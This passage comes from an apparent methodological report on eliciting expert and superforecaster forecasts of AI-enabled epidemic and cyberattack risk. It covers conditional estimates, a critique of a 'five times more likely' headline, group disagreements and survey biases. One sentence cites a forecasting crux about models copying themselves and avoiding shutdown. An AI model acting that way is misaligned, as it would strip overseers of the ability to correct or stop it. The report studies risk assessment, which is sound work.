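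The same formula means that if a pass would raise a respondent's estimate, a failure must lower it. For example, if a pass has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate by 1.2 percentage points, a failure must lower it by 0.13 points. A respondent who would raise her estimate after a pass but keep it the same after a failure has contradicted herself, which organisers can catch by asking about both results.

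When a study asks about a set of results that covers every possible outcome, the baseline must lie between the lowest and highest conditional estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for imagined repeats of the laboratory trial ranged from 0.3% to 1.3%. One of the institute's two baseline figures, 0.3%, is at the bottom of that range, so it would make sense only for someone almost certain of the least alarming result. The other, 0.2%, is below the range.

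The limit doesn't apply to every study. Righetti told his reviewers to give a baseline "absent AI progress", and the 25% in the cyberattack pilot was for a gang with no model. Neither baseline averages over whether the result occurs, so a respondent could be certain that it will occur and still give a much higher conditional estimate.

### Why medians can fail the test

An example with three invented respondents shows why readers should be careful when applying this test to a whole panel. Each respondent's baseline is the correct average of her other answers.

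| | Chance of a pass | Risk after a pass | Risk without one | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 30% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| Respondent C | 40% | 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Median | 30% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |

The medians in the last row would be inconsistent if one person held them all, because a 30% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes 0.45%, more than the whole baseline. But they come from different people, none of whom made a mistake. Medians can also look consistent when every respondent has contradicted herself.

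Organisers should therefore test each respondent's answers while she is still answering, by showing her the risk they imply if the result doesn't occur. If that risk is negative or looks absurd to her, she can decide which answers to change. A reader who has only the medians can use the test to find questions worth asking, but not to prove that the panellists contradicted themselves.

### The studies side by side

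The table shows the main changes in percentage points, as a ratio of the two probabilities, and as a ratio of the two odds.

| Study and result | Estimate | Points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Epidemic study, experts** | | | | |
| Model matches top virology team | 0.3% → 1.5% | +1.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% → 1.25% | +0.95 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.3% → 0.4% | +0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
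| **Lone attackers, laboratory and planning results** | | | | |
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | +0.9 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | +0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | +0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Laboratory trial panel** | | | | |
| Imagined: 25% succeed with models, 5% without | 0.3% → 0.7% | +0.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Imagined: 50% succeed | 0.3% → 1.3% | +1.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Actual result | 0.3% → 0.2% | −0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
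| **Cyberattack pilot, malware stage** | | | | |
| Models of early 2025 | 25% → 30–35% | +5 to 10 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Model solves the hardest tasks, low end | 25% → 40% | +15 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Model solves the hardest tasks, high end | 25% → 65% | +40 | 2.6 | 5.6 |

The last two columns are almost the same for rare events, because the chance that the event doesn't happen stays close to 100%, but they differ for common events. A gang with a 25% chance of success has odds of 1 to 3, and at 65% it has odds of nearly 2 to 1, which is 5.6 times as high. The odds rose slightly more than in the epidemic study, although the probability rose only 2.6-fold, compared with fivefold in that study.

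The ratio of probabilities makes the cyber change look small because the starting probability was already 25%, and five times that would be 125%. An expert who multiplied the gang's odds by 5.06, the same factor as in the epidemic study, would end up at 63%, which is only about two and a half times the starting probability. So estimates that AI makes epidemics "five times likelier" but malware only "two and a half times likelier" don't show that the experts were less impressed by the hacking tasks.

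Odds are the right measure for comparing how strongly people reacted. An official deciding what to do instead needs the change in percentage points, multiplied by the harm. In a model of a whole cyberattack, the ratio of probabilities matters, because a gang that succeeds 2.6 times as often does 2.6 times the damage if nothing else changes.

The comparison also slightly overstates the cyber result relative to the epidemic result, because only the epidemic study's baseline already included some chance of a pass. If that chance was 10%, it is fairer to compare the epidemic study's 1.5% after a pass with 0.17% without one, which gives an odds ratio of about nine.

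Odds also show how much the experts in the pilot by Murray and colleagues disagreed. For the hardest task, two experts' final answers raised the gang's odds by a factor of 1.8, while the other three experts' answers raised them by a factor of seven to nine.

### "Five times more likely"

In July 2025, TIME reported the epidemic study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The print version, TIME's *In the Loop* (2025), also compared the risk with what it had been "just a year ago". The argument was that experts had said the risk would be five times as high if a model matched a top team of virologists, and that models could now do so.

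Even if the rest of the argument is right, the estimates don't support the comparison with a year ago. Both 0.3% and 1.5% are estimates of the risk in 2028, based on different information. If a surveyor finds a crack in a house, the owner's estimate of the danger may go up fivefold in an afternoon, but the house is no weaker than it was that morning. Some of the danger from AI probably did grow over that year as models improved, but the study didn't measure by how much.

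Survey respondents should now put the risk in 2028 at about 1.5% if the result is the one they were asked to assume, they have learned nothing else relevant, they still stand by their earlier judgment, and safeguards are as they expected.

TIME relied on tests that compared models with individual virologists, but the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison with teams showed that models had met the condition as worded. It is less clear that these models match what respondents had in mind, since many may have pictured a more capable one.

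A conditional estimate shows how to react to one piece of news if we have learned nothing else, but we have learned a lot since. Models had probably also met the condition about long-form questions on biological threats. That should raise the estimate somewhat, but not by another large factor, because both results are evidence of the same progress. We can multiply likelihood ratios only when neither result already makes the other likely.

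The laboratory trial, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If respondents had started at 1.5% and the trial had then cut their odds by a third, as it did for the other panel's median, their estimate would be about 1%, a little over three times the baseline. The cut might have been larger for someone who already knew about the VCT result, because she would have expected more from the models.

**Stable judgment.** People may say that a result would change their minds and then find reasons why it shouldn't. Critics of the fivefold claim can defend doing so. A respondent who sees a model pass the test but still fail at longer projects has learned that the test is easier to pass than she thought, and she shouldn't ignore that. The reply is that organisers fix the estimates in advance to stop people from explaining away unwelcome results. If people discount every test once a model has passed it, no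 evaluation can ever change a decision. The only way to find out who is right about these respondents is to ask them again, which TIME reported the institute planned to do.

Until then, the best evidence comes from the panel for the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute first surveyed that panel in August 2025 or later, when both the VCT scores and the team comparison were public. The panel's definition of the harm was also broader. If informed people had moved to 1.5%, the median should have been near that, but it was 0.3%, and three-quarters of respondents gave 1% or less.

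They were different people, and some may not have heard about the VCT result or thought about it while answering. But the gap is large, and chance differences between the panels alone can't easily explain it. Either people react less strongly to real results than they say they will, or the first panel had something more dangerous in mind than a model that passes the VCT when it gave its 1.5% estimate. Either explanation would undermine the fivefold claim.

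The VCT question didn't specify any safeguards, so the 1.5% reflects whatever protection each respondent expected by 2028. The risk is lower if companies and governments have done more than respondents expected, and higher if they have done less.

Developers have strengthened the safeguards on their own best models, which favours a lower figure. But an official can't use 0.4% as the current risk either, because that estimate also assumed closed weights and compulsory screening of DNA orders. TIME noted in 2025 that the law didn't require DNA companies to screen what they made. Harvard's Belfer Center has recommended that the United States require screening of every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), including private orders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that open models also remain available, beyond the reach of any regulator.

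Even if all of this held, the conclusion would be about what the median respondent ought to believe. According to an online post, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered…*, the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 completed the survey, perhaps because it warned them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. If people worried about AI were more willing to spend that time, the panel could have overestimated both the total risk and how much AI adds to it.

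TIME did include caveats about rare events and about how badly respondents had predicted AI progress. In the same article, Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, made the more modest claim that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk" of an epidemic. The study supports his claim, but not a claim that the risk is now five times what it was.

### How much weight the laboratory trial got

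When the trial panel's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, its odds fell by a factor of 1.5. Someone who gave the median answer both times treated the trial's result as 1.5 times as likely in a future without a large outbreak as in a future with one. That is weak evidence compared with the VCT condition. Four independent results of this strength would cancel a likelihood ratio of 5.06, since 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06.

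Most people changed their estimates by even less than that, and the median change among the 65 respondents was zero. The median change was also zero among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. Eight of them kept their original answer, though the group's median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A respondent may make only a small revision because they think the trial provided little evidence about how much models help, or because they think novices' laboratory skill has little to do with the chance of an outbreak.

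We can roughly check the first reason using the results from Hong and colleagues, whose trial had four successes with models and five without. If we choose the best-fitting success rates under each assumption, these results are about 2.6 times as likely if models made no difference as if models doubled the chance of success, and almost 40 times as likely as if models multiplied it by five. The trial was therefore strong evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

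Suppose a respondent thought models were equally likely to make no difference, which would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.2%, or to double novices' success, which would put it at 0.4%. Her baseline would be 0.3%. After the trial, she should give the doubling a 28% chance and lower her estimate to about 0.26%. She would reach 0.2% only if she were certain that models made no difference.

So a respondent with these views who lowered their estimate all the way to 0.2% would have overreacted to the comparison between the groups. But fewer novices in the trial succeeded than the panel had expected, with or without models, which is a separate reason to lower the estimate.

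The second reason fits the panel's other answers better, because respondents sharply lowered their forecasts of novices' ability but lowered their estimates of the total risk by less.

How much they passed on indicates how much of the risk they attribute to novices. If the risk from novices is proportional to the number who can make a virus, and nothing else changes, then

share of the risk from novices = percentage fall in total risk / percentage fall in novices' ability.

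A respondent who halved her forecast of novices' ability and cut her estimate of the total risk by a third was attributing two-thirds of the risk to novices. A fall of a third would imply a share of at least one-third even if she had decided that no novice could make a virus. If she halved the forecast but left the total unchanged, she was attributing almost none of the risk to novices, unless rounding hid the change. The institute has both answers from each respondent, so it could calculate these shares and find out whether the people who hardly reacted to the trial doubted its result or thought that most of the danger comes from people other than novices.

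## Where domain experts and forecasters diverge, and whose numbers to trust

Several of these panels mixed domain experts with superforecasters, so a single median doesn't show whether the two groups agree. The two groups often disagreed in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk.

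### The 2022 tournament

The table shows each group's median probability by 2100, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineered pathogen** | | | |
| Kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
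| Causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| **Natural pathogen** | | | |
| Kills over 1% of people | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

The experts gave higher figures than the forecasters in every row except the one for a natural pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity, where the difference is too small to mean much. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction, so each of those expert medians is one person's answer.

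For engineered pathogens, the gap between experts and superforecasters grows with the size of the disaster, and it reversed for smaller attacks, which superforecasters thought more likely than experts did. The median expert expected no biological attack with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Their two medians add up to about 0.7% a year, more than twice the 0.3% baseline in the 2025 epidemic study.

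The experts expected no such attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050. Accidents could explain part of the discrepancy, and the two medians may come from different people. Williams suggests that some respondents did not connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or that the experts had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

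Nearly all of the difference between the two groups' median forecasts was about the years before 2050. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives their forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people. The experts' median was 8% by 2050, and the superforecasters' was 1.5%. For the years between 2050 and 2100, the experts added 2.25 percentage points and the superforecasters added 2.5.

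Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. The gap widened on extinction from engineered pathogens, because the superforecasters cut their median about tenfold while the experts raised theirs slightly. Half of the 14 biorisk experts had left by then, so the experts' rise may only reflect who stayed.

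Karger and colleagues think people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime.

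### Why the gap was smaller in 2025

In the epidemic study three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. Righetti also reports similar medians for the two groups in his survey on lone attackers.

Forecasts described as "similar" can still differ by a fair amount. In Righetti's survey, the median baseline was 0.2% for the six experts and 0.1% for all 11 reviewers, so the superforecasters' median must have been 0.1% or lower. In the epidemic study, if the 22 superforecasters' answers were ranked from lowest to highest, a standard 95% interval for their median would run from the 6th to the 17th, about the middle half of the group. Answers on this subject are usually so spread out that a sample of that size could easily miss a twofold or threefold gap.

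Still, experts and forecasters differed by far less than the hundredfold gap of 2022, probably mainly because the question was different. Participants in the epidemic study estimated the risk of 100,000 deaths in a single year, 2028, whereas the widest gap in the tournament was over human extinction by 2100. A conditional question also removes one source of disagreement, because everyone has to assume the same AI result.

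The experts were different too. The tournament recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and its biorisk experts included eight graduate students and only one professor. The epidemic study drew on leading molecular biology laboratories as well as biosecurity think tanks. Nobody has asked the 2025 experts the 2022 questions, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the different experts and how much from the different wording.

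### Who predicted the laboratory trial best

Agreement between experts and forecasters doesn't show that either group is right. The trial with novices allowed a direct comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute had asked both groups to predict how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
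| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the two, so the people who knew most about laboratory work with viruses made the least accurate predictions about it.

The statistical support for this ranking is weak. The institute used t-tests to check whether each group differed from the others by more than chance would explain, and no p-value was below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the model group and 0.179 for the internet group, and comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.239 and 0.727 respectively. T-tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a real difference between typical members.

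The institute also used a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling each group's answers at random to see how often the ranking stayed the same. In more than 75% of the resamples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The institute calls this order robust, but that word is too strong if the order changed in up to a quarter of the resamples.

A footnote contains somewhat stronger evidence. The most accurate fifth of participants on the institute's 12 scored questions consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, all 17 virologists would miss the top 15 only about 1.5% of the time. But the scoring rule rewards well-judged ranges as well as good central estimates, and superforecasters have practice at giving ranges.

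The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed with the internet alone, which they put at 30%. They expected models to raise that rate by a third, to 40%, while the superforecasters expected models to double the success rate. In the trial, the rate was slightly lower with models, so the virologists came closer on the models' effect, which matters most for judging a model.

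The fifth of the panel that predicted the trial most accurately gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so they disagreed with each other far more than they differed from everyone else. Two-thirds of them were superforecasters, and their lower median may reflect superforecasters' general outlook more than anything they understood about the trial.

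### The record on AI progress

Superforecasters have done worse on questions about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that have known answers. Four of these were about AI. Three concerned scores on benchmarks for competition mathematics, exam questions across many subjects, and reading long texts, and the fourth concerned the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

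| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the outcomes two and a half times as much probability on average.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025, shows the same tendency. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), panel member Benjamin Todd compares the panel's forecasts with events. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. He reports that models reached 40% by the end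 of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Expertise in AI did little to prevent forecasting errors. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

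Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% against a result of 40.7%. The survey's one large error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters for estimating misuse because SaferAI used Cybench in both of its cyberattack studies.

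Superforecasters have also revised their views faster. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected models to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, so it is no longer safe to assume that superforecasters expect slower progress. Both groups were still too cautious about the near future. They expected models to reach tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but one reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

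Forecasters can underestimate what models can do without underestimating the harm that results. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, although models became far more capable than they had predicted. Similarly, a respondent asked about misuse could expect benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they do and still forecast the risk of epidemics correctly.

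### What the groups disagree about

Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and assume that change will be slow. This hurt them on AI but helped them elsewhere, such as on the tournament's question about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters predicted $4.50 a kilogram and experts predicted $3.50, but the cost in 2024 was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate. Neither group did better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

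Experts and forecasters can disagree even when they share a base rate, because they must decide how far to adjust it. For natural pathogens, Williams reports that teams most often put the historical rate of a pandemic killing over 1% of people at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a chance of 20–24% by 2100. Both groups gave much lower forecasts, mainly because medicine has improved. The superforecasters' median was about a sixth of the historical figure, and the experts' was over a third. No biological attack on record has killed more than 100,000 people, so forecasts of one depend almost entirely on whether new technology is expected to change that.

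Virologists were not the most sceptical of novices, despite their tacit knowledge and their experience of how often experiments fail. They may have forgotten how long they took to learn, or have been thinking of the motivated students they train. Whatever the reason, someone who thinks that 30% of novices can already do the work should see more danger without AI and less room for AI to add to it.

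Recruitment may explain as much of the gap between experts and superforecasters as knowledge does. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism treats catastrophic risk as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Knowledge of viruses can't explain a high estimate of nuclear risk, so part of the gap probably comes from a general outlook that participants already had.

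Views on AI affect forecasts of extreme outcomes the most, because an expert who expects machines to become far more capable than people within decades has a reason to think an engineered pandemic could be worse than any in history.

### What happens when opponents work together

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the source of the disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work on a question together. The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, ran for eight weeks in 2023 and concerned human extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI, not misuse in particular. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were worried about this risk.

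The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to a demonstration, while the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one.

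Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5. This is partly because a sceptic's estimate can change by a large factor and still move very few percentage points. In the institute's illustration, a sceptic who starts at 1% would go to 3.4% if the crux event happened and to 0.4% if it did not.

As with engineered pathogens, much of the dispute was about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

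By contrast, the panel for the laboratory trial moved closer to agreement after its members saw a real result and each other's forecasts. Organisers who want agreement should probably spend less on debate and more on experiments where the two sides predict different outcomes.

### Weighting the groups

Neither group's estimates of the chance of an epidemic deserve much more trust than the other's. Superforecasters predicted the results of one trial more accurately, which is a reason to favour their estimates of how novices will perform, but little reason to favour their estimates of how many people want to start an epidemic. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so the fact that accurate forecasters give low estimates is not a good reason to discard the high ones.

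Organisers should publish each group's results separately, with the number of respondents and the spread of answers. The spread matters because people within a group can disagree more than the groups do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected models to score at least 60% by 2030.

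If an official needs one number, the simplest fair method is to average each group's answers and then give the two averages equal weight. Pooling all the individual answers would instead weight each group by its size. In the epidemic study, the experts would get about two-thirds of the weight only because there were 46 of them and 22 superforecasters.

Anyone combining the two groups' forecasts should check whether the weights matter before arguing about them. Suppose the experts' average is 2% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%. Raising the experts' weight from a third to two-thirds raises the combined risk from 1% to 1.5%, which will rarely change a decision. But if the figures are 1% and 0.01%, as for extinction from engineered pathogens, the combined figure is roughly 1% times the experts' weight. The average then depends mostly on the chosen weight, so it is better to show what follows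 from each group's figure.

Clancy uses both groups' forecasts to examine whether speeding up science is worth the added danger from engineered viruses. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, one version of his model advises against faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, a threshold that is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures. He leans towards the superforecasters but gives both results so that readers who disagree can still use his work.

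Neither group should be the only source for the probability that a model will reach a given result by a given date. Organisers can estimate that probability from current scores and recent trends, and ask the panel only for the risk with and without the result. In the earlier VCT example, raising the chance of a pass from 10% to 60% at least tripled the baseline, even though the respondent's views about epidemics did not change.

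If the groups still disagree, asking them to estimate each component of the risk will show which components they disagree about. If virologists think 30% of novices can do the laboratory work and superforecasters think 8%, an eight-week trial can resolve the disagreement. A trial can't measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic, so if the groups disagree about that, the official should see both estimates.

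## Biases in the answers and the checks that reveal them

Experts and superforecasters can agree and both be wrong if something about the survey shifted everyone's answers in the same direction. Adding respondents doesn't remove this error, but organisers can often detect it by changing one feature of the survey for some respondents and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

Only some of these biases have been observed in surveys about AI or catastrophic risk. The evidence for the others comes from general research on judgement, and those biases may be weaker or stronger in a panel of virologists.

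### Tasks in rising order

Some experts in the cyberattack pilot told Murray, Papadatos and colleagues that seeing the tasks from easiest to hardest had inclined them to raise their answer each time. An expert who has just written 30% starts from 30% on the next task, and the order suggests that her next answer should be higher.

The published answers fit this account, though they don't prove it. The five experts with complete answers made 20 moves from one task to the next, and their final estimates rose in 17, fell in two and stayed the same in one. A model that solves a harder task can presumably solve the easier ones too, so a rise is usually correct and any bias would be in its size. One expert wrote that Unbreakable didn't seem much harder than the task before it, but still raised their estimate from 27% to 30%, saying it needed deeper knowledge of Python. Both falls were also at Unbreakable,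 from experts who thought it tedious or of little direct use to an attacker.

Giving each expert the tasks in a random order shows whether the order affects their answers. If Frog WAF, the hardest task, averaged 50% among people who saw it first and 58% among those who saw it last, the order would account for eight points. The experts have to answer alone, before any discussion. If one discussion group worked from the easiest task to the hardest and the other from the hardest to the easiest, nobody could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the group.

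A small panel can't measure the drift this way. The final answers for Frog WAF varied so widely that organisers would need about 54 experts in each half of the panel for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. With only seven experts, organisers can still show all five tasks before anyone answers the first, and let everyone revise their answers at the end.

### Anchoring on a supplied number

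Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a number already seen, such as the pilot's 25% baseline. A shared baseline makes it easier to compare the experts' views of what AI adds, but if 25% is wrong, the error carries over into every later estimate.

Organisers could test for anchoring by giving half the panel a different baseline from another honest source, such as 10% instead of 25%. Different answers alone wouldn't prove a bias, because respondents who trust the baseline should use it. A respondent who thinks a model multiplies the gang's odds by 1.6 should answer about 35% if given the 25% baseline and about 15% if given the 10% one. A large difference would be more worrying among people with good information of their own, such as investigators who have handled hundreds of these attacks.

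Righetti's reviewers had a stronger anchor, since they read his estimate of every component along with his reasons. He describes a trade-off between giving people detailed information and anchoring them to it. Without the draft, a virologist might have had to guess how many people hold science degrees or how long terrorists usually persist with a plot. Her ignorance of facts that anyone could look up would then appear in the results as disagreement about the risk. A reasonable compromise is to give reviewers the evidence first and the author's own estimates only after everyone has answered once.

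The reviewers did disagree with his figures in places. The median superforecaster's estimate of how likely science graduates were to attempt an attack was about three times his. Without AI, the median expert estimated that 75,000 people could make a virus and avoid being stopped, close to his 89,000. Under his main condition, the median expert's estimate was 350,000, far below his 981,000.

A better test may be possible with existing data. The five superforecasters had all answered the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey, which asked about closely related quantities, shortly before they read his draft. Comparing each person's answers in the two surveys would give some idea of how much the draft changed their answers.

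Another check is to plant errors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after replacing three of them with false figures and false reasons. He objected to all three, but this is stronger evidence if he objected to few of the genuine ones. If he objected to none of those, he had a 1 in 220 chance of picking the right three by luck. If he objected to six of the twelve overall, that chance was 9%. The test also involved only one expert, and he was reviewing figures for attacks without AI, which he knew from experience. Nobody has experience of a hypothetical model, so a supplied number may influence experts more when they estimate its effects.

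### Many steps multiplied together

When respondents estimate the probability of each step in a long chain, the product of their estimates tends to be too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about this error, which is called the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that respondents are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If an attack has seven steps and each really succeeds 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 70% of the time, but a respondent who never goes above 85% will calculate at most 32%.

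The other cause is forgetting that whoever reaches a later step has already passed the earlier ones. Suppose 1% of science graduates could make a virus, and 5% of all graduates could avoid being stopped. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%. But the few who can make a virus are probably unusually careful and determined. If a third of them could avoid being stopped, the right answer is 0.33%, more than six times as high.

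Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that splitting a step in a chain into specific routes will inevitably miss some that an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for. They therefore leave a step whole when there is data on how often it succeeds but not on which routes were used. Their formula has room for a "leak" term to cover unlisted routes, but they set it to zero for simplicity. If two listed routes into a network each work 10% of the time, independently of each other, at least one works 19% of the time. An unlisted, independent route that works 5% of the time would raise this to 23%.

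Answers can also be too low. One of Righetti's reviewers was wary of "double-dipping", or counting the same help from AI twice, in a model that multiplies the estimates for all its steps. This caution is sensible if two steps describe the same help, but a respondent who lowers their estimate at every step because of it will underestimate the total.

If the fallacy lowers the baseline and the conditional estimate by the same factor, their ratio will still be right, but the added risk in percentage points will be too small. Officials need the percentage-point figure to weigh the cost of safeguards.

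There is little evidence of how much this has distorted estimates of AI misuse. Righetti's reviewers mostly gave overall estimates close to the product of their component estimates, but seeing that product first may have anchored them. A cleaner check would have one group estimate only the components and another only the total.

### Very small probabilities

The way a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. In a survey of the public run alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

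Percentages probably push answers up because 1% already looks tiny. In the "1 in X" format, a million is as easy to write as a hundred, and the examples may have suggested that large numbers were expected. Since the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which mattered more. Separating the two effects would take four groups, so that each format is tested with and without examples. Other AI surveys have split respondents in a similar way. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave some people a fixed date and asked for a probability, and gave the others a fixed probability and asked for a date.

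An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement of the tournament, gave the personal view that the format probably affected participants less. Most of the experts already had opinions on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Superforecasters' experience with probabilities should also reduce the effect in misuse surveys. The argument about existing opinions is weaker there, because few experts will have formed a view about the risk of an epidemic given a particular test score before someone asks them.

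Righetti's list of eight reference events has no examples between the 1 in 140 chance that a random person is a millionaire and the 1 in 15,000 chance that a random American is a Harvard student. His reviewers most needed examples in that range, because it contains both of their median risk estimates, 0.1% (1 in 1,000) and 0.6% (about 1 in 170). Organisers should choose several examples from the range where they expect most answers to fall, and some from well outside it so that the list doesn't suggest an answer.

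Advice from other fields on how to write probabilities is mixed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%. But it warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. The warning is about readers, but someone comparing two of her own estimates could make the same mistake.

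A fixed, large denominator avoids both problems. Organisers can ask how many of 100,000 possible versions of 2028 include an epidemic, so that 0.3% becomes 300 and 1.5% becomes 1,500. With a denominator of 1,000, a respondent who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 might write 1, overstating it a hundredfold. The survey page can then show respondents their answers in other forms, such as "0.3%, or about once every 333 years", and ask whether they still agree.

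### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence is well documented in other fields, and Righetti's survey contains a sign of it. Reviewers were supposed to give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value. In several cases, two reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

Comparing experts' ranges can reveal overconfidence even when nobody knows the true values. If two people are well calibrated, each one's 90% range misses the true value 10% of the time, so one or both will miss at most 20% of the time. When neither misses, both ranges contain the true value and therefore overlap. If more than a fifth of all pairs fail to overlap across many questions, the panel is overconfident. This check only works for quantities that have a true value, such as the number of people who could make a virus.

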